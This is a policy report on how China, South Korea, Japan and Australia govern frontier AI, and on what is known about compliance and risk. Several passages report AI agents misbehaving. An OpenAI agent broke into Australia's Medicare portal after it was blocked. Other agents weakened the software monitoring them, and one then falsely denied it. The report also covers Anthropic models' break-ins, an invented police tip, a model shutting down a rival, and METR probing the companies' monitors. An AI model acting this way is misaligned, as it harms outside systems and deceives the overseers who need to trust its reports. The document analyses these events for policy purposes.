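China, South Korea, Japan and Australia all signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but they have since taken different approaches to governing frontier AI. In China, a company must register a chatbot with the state before the public can use it. South Korea has a law with safety duties for frontier models, but its government said in January 2026 that no model in the world yet met the criteria for those duties. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and Australia has no law aimed at frontier developers. Both now plan binding rules, with bills due in 2027.

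### China: registration before launch

China has built up its AI rules piece by piece. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues most of them, often jointly with other ministries.

| Measure | Date | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Yes |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Yes |
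| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Published September 2025 | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Yes, but its article on AI mostly sets policy for the state |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Published May 2026 | Not by themselves |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | In force July 2026 | Yes |

The 2023 interim measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. An app that only calls a registered model goes through a simpler local registration.

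This process is close to licensing, although its Chinese name means "filing", which suggests that a company only has to notify the regulator. Officials review the assessment and put their own questions to the model, and the company can't lawfully open the service to the public until they are satisfied.

The tests are mostly about what a model says. A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power. Others include discrimination, breaches of intellectual property and privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions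 it should refuse. A third set contains questions it should answer, many about Chinese politics and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of those. Without this last test, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything that sounded political.

A model could do well on all of this and still be dangerously good at hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. The interim measures also exempt research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. If an unreleased Chinese model broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the measures would not apply, though Chinese law against hacking might.

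The labelling measures require a visible label on AI-generated material that could mislead people, such as a realistic face or voice, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when a post is, or appears to be, AI-generated. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026 and names labelling as one of the main reasons.

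Framework 2.0 comes closest to covering the same risks as Western frontier AI laws. It recommends precautions against people using AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and against humans losing control of advanced systems. It is guidance from a standards committee and companies are not legally required to follow it, although The News International's *South Korea passes world's first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* lists it among the laws that China has passed.

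The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its new article on AI adds few obligations for developers. The article commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. That fine can apply to any company that runs a network, including AI companies.

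In 2026 the Chinese authorities turned to AI companions and agents. The interim measures on human-like services cover AI that imitates a personality and has continuing emotional contact with users. They ban content that encourages self-harm or induces emotional dependency, and give children extra protection, according to *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. They also require security assessments and algorithm filings.

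The guidelines on agents are partly a response to security flaws. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities linked to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in two weeks of April. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered system in which agents in sensitive fields such as healthcare face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while the rest are left to self-regulation. Companies will not have to comply until the authorities write the standards and give them legal force. The guidelines promote agents at least as much as they control them, aiming for 70% of major industries to adopt agents by 2027 and approving 19 uses for them.

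### South Korea: duties that no model had triggered

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers AI in critical fields such as energy and transport, labels for AI-generated content, and the safety of "high-performance" models. Officials called the safety rules a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. This claim is doubtful because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025.

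The act's enforcement decree sets the compute threshold for safety duties at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The duties apply only if the model also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. These extra conditions may explain why the government believed in January that no model, Korean or foreign, qualified, although a handful had probably passed the threshold.

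The developer of a model that did qualify would have to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. If the developer failed to do so, the ministry would first order it to comply, and the developer would face a fine only if it ignored the order. The maximum fine would be 30 million won (about $20,300), while California's maximum for a single violation is almost fifty times as high.

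The government is not yet enforcing even that fine. It promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not investigate or penalise companies, and said it might extend it. The grace period could end in January 2027 at the earliest.

Foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea if they have global revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million), Korean revenue of 10 billion won, or more than a million daily users there. Officials expect this requirement to apply to only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI (Cho 2026, *Could you be fined for AI content?*). It may prove one of the act's more useful provisions, since it gives the ministry someone to contact when a foreign model causes trouble.

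Korean start-ups complained at the outset about having to go first. Six months later, companies still weren't sure how officials would decide what counts as high-impact AI, the business daily 이데일리 reported in *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). But in October, Amazon Web Services held up South Korea's preference for guidance over punishment as an example for other countries (심, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, 2026). Amazon sells AI services in South Korea, so it had a commercial reason to approve of a year without fines.

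### Japan: cooperation, and companies that didn't cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. An official summary from Japanese Law Translation says the act was passed because Japan was lagging behind in developing and using AI and many citizens were worried about the technology. The act created a strategy headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister attends. Article 16 lets the government gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and offer companies guidance and advice, but it provides no penalty for companies that ignore them.

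The guidelines under the act are also non-binding and encourage each company to take measures that suit its circumstances, as Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) explains. In August 2026 the government drafted a code on training data under which a company can either comply or explain publicly why it won't. The code is non-binding, although the headline of Adnkronos' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026) makes it sound like a legal duty.

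In May the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had already proposed considering fines under the act, according to MLex (2026). A government working group took up the question in October, and in its outline of 18 November it acknowledged that some companies had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a detailed account by a small Japanese news site, notes that the outline doesn't name the companies or the investigations, so it is impossible to tell how serious the refusals were. Still, the outline is direct evidence that some companies didn't cooperate, and it comes from a government that wanted the voluntary approach to work.

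A government panel presented a fuller draft on 27 November. It would apply to high-performance AI services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk there, including foreign ones, and might use training compute to measure performance. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), companies' main duties would be to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and to tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The reporting duty would cover some near misses that the American state laws leave out.

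Under the draft, the government would first recommend that a company correct unsafe conduct, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. The draft deliberately reserves penalties for companies that disobey the order or refuse a request for information, and does not punish the unsafe conduct itself. The newspaper Nikkei reported a possible maximum penalty of 100 million yen, about $627,000, but the official text sets no figure. The text also leaves open whether officials should be able to inspect a company's premises.

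Companies disagreed about how strictly Japan should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported mandatory incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before release. It also wanted to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan, which would bring back the weakness in California's definition. SB Intuitions, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, was more concerned with holding foreign companies to the same rules as domestic ones. OpenAI's submission is confidential.

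The government plans a public consultation and expects to send a bill to parliament in 2027. Until the bill passes, a company can decline to answer.

### Australia: guardrails proposed and dropped

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory "guardrails", such as testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and for advanced general-purpose models. It abandoned them on 2 December 2025. Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* explains that a new National AI Plan relied instead on existing laws, with updates where needed, and on guidance to business.

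The plan also established an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million but no statutory powers. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that experts were divided. The law professor Niloufer Selvadurai welcomed the decision to look for gaps in existing law before writing new ones. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared this approach to regulating drones with road rules. She singled out agents, which carry out tasks as well as generating text, as the risk that existing laws would miss. An incident involving an agent illustrated this risk six months later.

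The government had started to change its mind before it knew about the breach. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a speech that Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) calls a significant shift. Five days later ministers published safety priorities that included a legal "duty of care" requiring AI companies to build in safety from the start. They also created an Office of AI to oversee national standards. So the breach can't explain why Australia returned to regulation, though it helps explain how far the later proposals went.

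### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

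OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government agreed that the direct effects were minor. The delay caused more of the anger, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| What had to happen | When it happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
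| OpenAI tells the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | At least 29 days more |
| The agency's warning reaches the prime minister's office | 19 September | 9 days more |

OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it the next afternoon in a daily check, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September rated the incident "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. Albanese announced a new regulator less than eight weeks later.

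A reporting law with a 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to warn the government by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But no deadline would have helped in the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't discover its agent's breach until it went back over billions of past agent runs. The government itself was responsible for the last nine days of delay.

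### What Australia now proposes

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which it has not published in full. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. This duty would be much broader than California's. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report incidents.

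The new regulator would oversee security controls while companies develop and deploy models. It could impose "significant penalties" on a company that broke the rules, refused independent checks of its models by the AI Safety Institute or failed to report an incident quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. It would apply to a company that develops a model that does something harmful, if the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. This would avoid the difficulty of proving that anyone at the company intended a break-in.

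OpenAI will probably face no consequences. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but the police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Whether existing hacking law could apply to the company remains untested.

None of this is law yet. The government expects to finish its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce legislation in 2027. It hasn't announced the size of the penalties or the reporting deadline. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the regulator would find people able to test frontier models. The US government may object, since it has already attacked Australia's plans to make online platforms responsible for users' safety.

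### Does China regulate AI?

A Chinese company needs the state's clearance to launch a public chatbot, so opponents of Western AI rules are wrong when they say, as they sometimes do, that China doesn't regulate AI. They usually say this to argue that regulation would let China take the lead. American companies need no such clearance at home, despite recent pressure to submit to security reviews, and nothing proposed so far in Japan or Australia goes as far as a general approval requirement.

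The rules also change what companies offer. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's most popular AI apps, told users that they would shut down customised agents by 15 July 2026, the day the measures on human-like AI took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested over their lost chat histories. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) notes that Doubao gave only "product adjustments" as its reason, but the timing strongly suggests that the measures were the cause. The measures did not ban such agents outright, so the companies evidently chose to drop the features, at least for a time, rather than make them comply by the deadline.

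China has little binding law on catastrophic risk. Its binding AI measures do not require developers to publish a safety framework, test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, or report losing control of a model. The EU requires most of this from the largest developers, and California requires some of it. China covers these dangers mainly in Framework 2.0, which is voluntary.

Chinese officials already examine models before launch, so they could quickly add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge by revising a technical standard. US officials would need Congress to pass a law giving them the same power. Chinese officials may already ask some companies for such tests in private, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

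## How well have these measures worked so far?

These measures can be judged by whether companies complied, whether regulators learned something new, and whether risk fell. These questions need separate answers because a company can comply without telling regulators anything new, and regulators can learn a lot without risk falling. Researchers have mostly studied compliance, mainly with voluntary promises. There is some evidence on what regulators learned, nearly all of it from 2026, and very little on whether risk fell.

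### Did companies keep their voluntary promises?

The most careful study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the commitments companies made to the Biden White House from 2023. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models, and scored all 16 signatories on what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

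The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no such material mostly got full marks by default, but the eight that do make it still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

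A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence of action, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

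The scores also can't show that the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

Each signatory of the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Eight of the 20 still hadn't done so that November, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

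*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low. The researchers accept that this may be natural in such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. This vagueness matters more now that California enforces the frameworks.

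*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning each promise into "controls", specific procedures that a reviewer can check. For example, a promise to "test thoroughly before release" could become a rule that a named manager must sign off on a list of tests, with the results attached. A reviewer can easily check whether the manager signed, but it is harder to judge whether the tests were good.

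### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, regularly grades the main developers. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June, including the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
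|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" refers to plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. It was the weakest area across the industry.

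The grades are expert opinions, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. At least one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can raise its grade by being more open without making its models safer. The evidence also ends before the summer's break-ins. The index is more useful for comparing companies' stated policies, and how they change, than for measuring danger.

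Mistral's last place suggests that companies shouldn't be judged by the laws of their home country. The EU has the strictest frontier rules in the West, and Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the institute was still urging the company to publish a full safety framework. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone when the reviewers gathered their evidence.

The strongest promise made at Seoul was to hold back a model whose risks the company can't control. The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model comes close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had set up a lasting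 alternative.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended his company's change as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But a promise to pause is only useful if companies keep it when pausing would hurt their business, and companies rewrote their promises as their models became more dangerous.

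### The first year of SB 53

The large American developers have mostly met the most visible requirement of California's law, which is to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies did less after the Seoul summit, and the improvement is probably due in part to the law. The institute's reviewers still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

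A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode accuses Anthropic of promising less for this reason. He says its "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its better-known safety policy, is weaker than that policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, describes the dispute. Amodei replied, as he did on pausing, that the company needs flexibility.

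The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards meant for high-risk models. OpenAI had put the model in its high-risk category for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) explains that the framework calls for safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

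OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone on long tasks. But it admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

That admission helps OpenAI legally, because a court might well hesitate to fine a company for breaking a promise that can reasonably be read in two ways. But it hurts OpenAI in other respects, because OpenAI wrote the framework and offered its narrower reading on the day it released a model that would not have met the broader one. By early December there was no sign that California's Attorney General had sued OpenAI or anyone else under SB 53.

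Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents companies have reported, because California's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. The state didn't require companies to report the most prominent incident of the year, the Hugging Face break-in. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer and twelve co-authors published in November, treated some basic questions as open, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

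Less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California's politicians had already moved to add to it. In September Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI audits. One sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On 18 November the state published recommendations for more legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

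### What did governments and the public find out?

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Four days later the company described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitors them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News that this could be harmless over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

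These disclosures were valuable because they gave governments something specific to respond to. A company can explain away one break-in as an accident, but 19 cases look like a pattern. They are much less useful as statistics, because OpenAI chose what to look for and what to publish. A company with no published cases may have safer agents or may not have searched.

They were also late. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. Australia's government heard about the Medicare breach almost three months after it happened, and the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) describes officials as "caught unawares" by the Hugging Face attack.

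A company can easily miss its own incidents, as Anthropic did. In the search behind its July announcement, it overlooked another set of test runs with internet access, which included a fourth break-in, from January. It discovered these runs in August only because it was assembling records for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

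Preparing for an outside review uncovered an incident that the company's own search had missed. This counts in favour of mandatory audits, although the Illinois audits cover documents and compliance and wouldn't necessarily involve such a search.

In October Anthropic reported some less serious cases on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to demonstrate how to interact with web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. Its instructions hadn't specifically ruled out submitting forms. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) reports that the message ended up as spam and never reached the investigators.

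A company that discloses an incident also gets to explain it first. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that its models had misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was attributing the break-ins to poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A legislator who had read only the letter would have misunderstood what caused the break-ins.

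Anthropic's regular risk reports are more candid than that letter. In the 186-page August edition, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The company hadn't noticed the gap at the time, and it's hard to see how an outside official reading its framework would have found it.

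### Has the risk fallen?

During SB 53's first year, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In one experiment that contributed to the change, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. Models became much more capable over those months, and the risk might have risen further without any rules, so the higher rating doesn't show that regulation failed.

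The best outside check on these ratings comes from METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

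If risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. And if the company's methods can't reliably detect a higher risk, its next report could again rate the risk as low after it has risen.

The review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. METR had much better access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The group again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

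METR raised similar doubts about the February edition. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update, but when a company sets and changes its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, someone outside the company needs to check those decisions.

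METR also tested some safeguards directly. Its staff spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR reports several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic and a number at OpenAI. Fixing such flaws should make a company safer, so of the measures on record, this testing comes about as close as any to directly reducing risk. But the companies invited the testers, and no law requires them to do so again.

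Some companies changed their behaviour after the summer's incidents. OpenAI announced in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its controls worked. Public scrutiny may have encouraged these steps, which probably made further break-ins less likely. But the companies acted after their own models had attacked outsiders, and no regulator had ordered the changes.

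David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, doubts that better rules alone would be enough. He resigned in the autumn, saying that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough, and argued that the deeper problem was their culture. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his statement at length. This is one former employee's view, but he knew better than most what the published reports were based on.

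Nobody has yet compared similar developers with and without a particular rule, and this would be hard because the same few companies fall under nearly all the rules at once. The American export-control letter of June 2026 is the clearest case of a government keeping a frontier model from its users. But if other public models had similar weaknesses, as Anthropic maintained, attackers could have used those models instead.

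## Who opposes regulation, and what do they argue?

There is so little evidence that these rules have reduced risk that the case against them deserves serious consideration. In the United States, the people making that case are mostly technology investors and executives with a lot of money at stake. Most ask for a light national law to replace the state ones, and hardly any say they want no law at all.

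### The opponents and what they have at stake

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, is at the centre of the campaign. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, it is the richest venture capital firm in Silicon Valley and has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool. It also owns a stake in OpenAI. Rules that delay new models or make them more expensive to build could reduce the value of these investments.

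Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call start-ups "Little Tech", say they are defending them against Big Tech, and promise to support politicians who help start-ups and oppose those who don't, whatever their party. Critics doubt the label. Masnick and Bode, in *marc andreessen*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, point out that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the founders' firm simply spends money to promote its own portfolio. That is a reasonable description of the firm's incentives, but it doesn't show whether the firm's arguments are right.

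David Sacks, another venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now co-chairs a White House advisory council on technology. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that while in office he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, though he sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. The ethics scholar Kathleen Clark called the waivers that allowed this a sham. Sacks replied that the government's ethics office had approved them, and that selling investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars had cost him a lot of money. Even if it did, he may well have stood to gain from the investments his firm kept. Its portfolio includes SpaceX, one of the six companies in the White House Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside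 the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

Other investors behind Leading the Future include Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir, and Ron Conway, who has long invested his own money in very young companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and federal requirements that slowed its releases could hurt its profits.

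Meta has its own super PACs for state elections. The new duties would apply to it directly as a large developer, and it had already refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Trade and advocacy groups make similar arguments. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, has often sued states over their internet laws. In *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI*, the smaller Alliance for the Future calls for one national policy in place of "fifty distinct and contradictory ones".

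### What they say they want

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the oldest and least compromising of these texts, Andreessen (2023) writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are a form of murder. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of what he describes as a sixty-year campaign against technology. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, which would mean that delay mostly hurts everyone else. But if a developer also bears only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, it has too little reason to prevent one.

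The manifesto proposes no legislation, but a16z's later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* does, and it is much milder. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* dates the roadmap to the week after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The firm wants Congress to protect children who use chatbots, let AI companies share information about cybercrime without breaking antitrust law, and perhaps have a federal office test models for dangerous abilities. Developers of powerful models would have to publish each model's developer, release date, intended uses, supported languages and terms of use, and the period its training data covers.

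A company could answer all of those questions without running any safety tests. Much of the list matches the basic information that California's SB 53 already requires from every frontier developer. The list leaves out what the law also requires from large developers, such as a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and the plan doesn't require anyone to report incidents.

There is also some reason to doubt how much a16z cares about passing a national law, as opposed to removing the state ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a16z and OpenAI both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws earlier in 2025. The moratorium would have blocked state laws before Congress had passed anything to replace them.

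Leading the Future's stated position is vaguer, and could be used to support or oppose almost any bill. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes the group as opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and its spokesman as wanting a "strong, responsible" national framework.

Sacks has come closest to opposing any new law. In March 2026 he was promoting a White House plan for Congress that would let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection but said they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). By September he thought existing product liability and fraud laws were largely enough for now. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said concern about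 AI was "becoming a panic".

### Fifty states, fifty sets of rules

*Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by lockestep1776, argues that fifty legislatures should not write separate rules on how to build a frontier model, because a developer trains it once and then offers it everywhere. The paper argues this better than most of the industry's own material does. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company covered by both laws has to meet the shorter deadline, so New York's legislators in effect decide how quickly a company in Palo Alto must report.

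Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* counts more than 1,000 AI bills in the states in 2025, about 11% of which became law. Andreessen calls a patchwork of rules across 50 states "a startup killer". Frazier makes a constitutional argument. In *Kevin Frazier Testimony*, he told a House hearing that matters affecting the whole country's economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, even when Congress has not acted on them.

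The best reply to the argument that state laws create a patchwork is that frontier rules are the most uniform part of state AI law. Only three states have them, the three laws share most of their text, and a company that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Each law also lets state officials accept a comparable federal reporting standard instead.

The hundred or so other laws are less consistent with one another. Most deal with deepfakes or with telling people how AI systems work. lockestep1776's other example, a more serious conflict, comes from this group. In Texas an AI system breaks the law only if someone intended to discriminate, whereas in Illinois an employer can be liable for discriminatory results alone. But a16z would let states keep policing harmful uses, including discrimination, so its plan would remove the three laws that nearly match while leaving many of the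 inconsistent ones in place.

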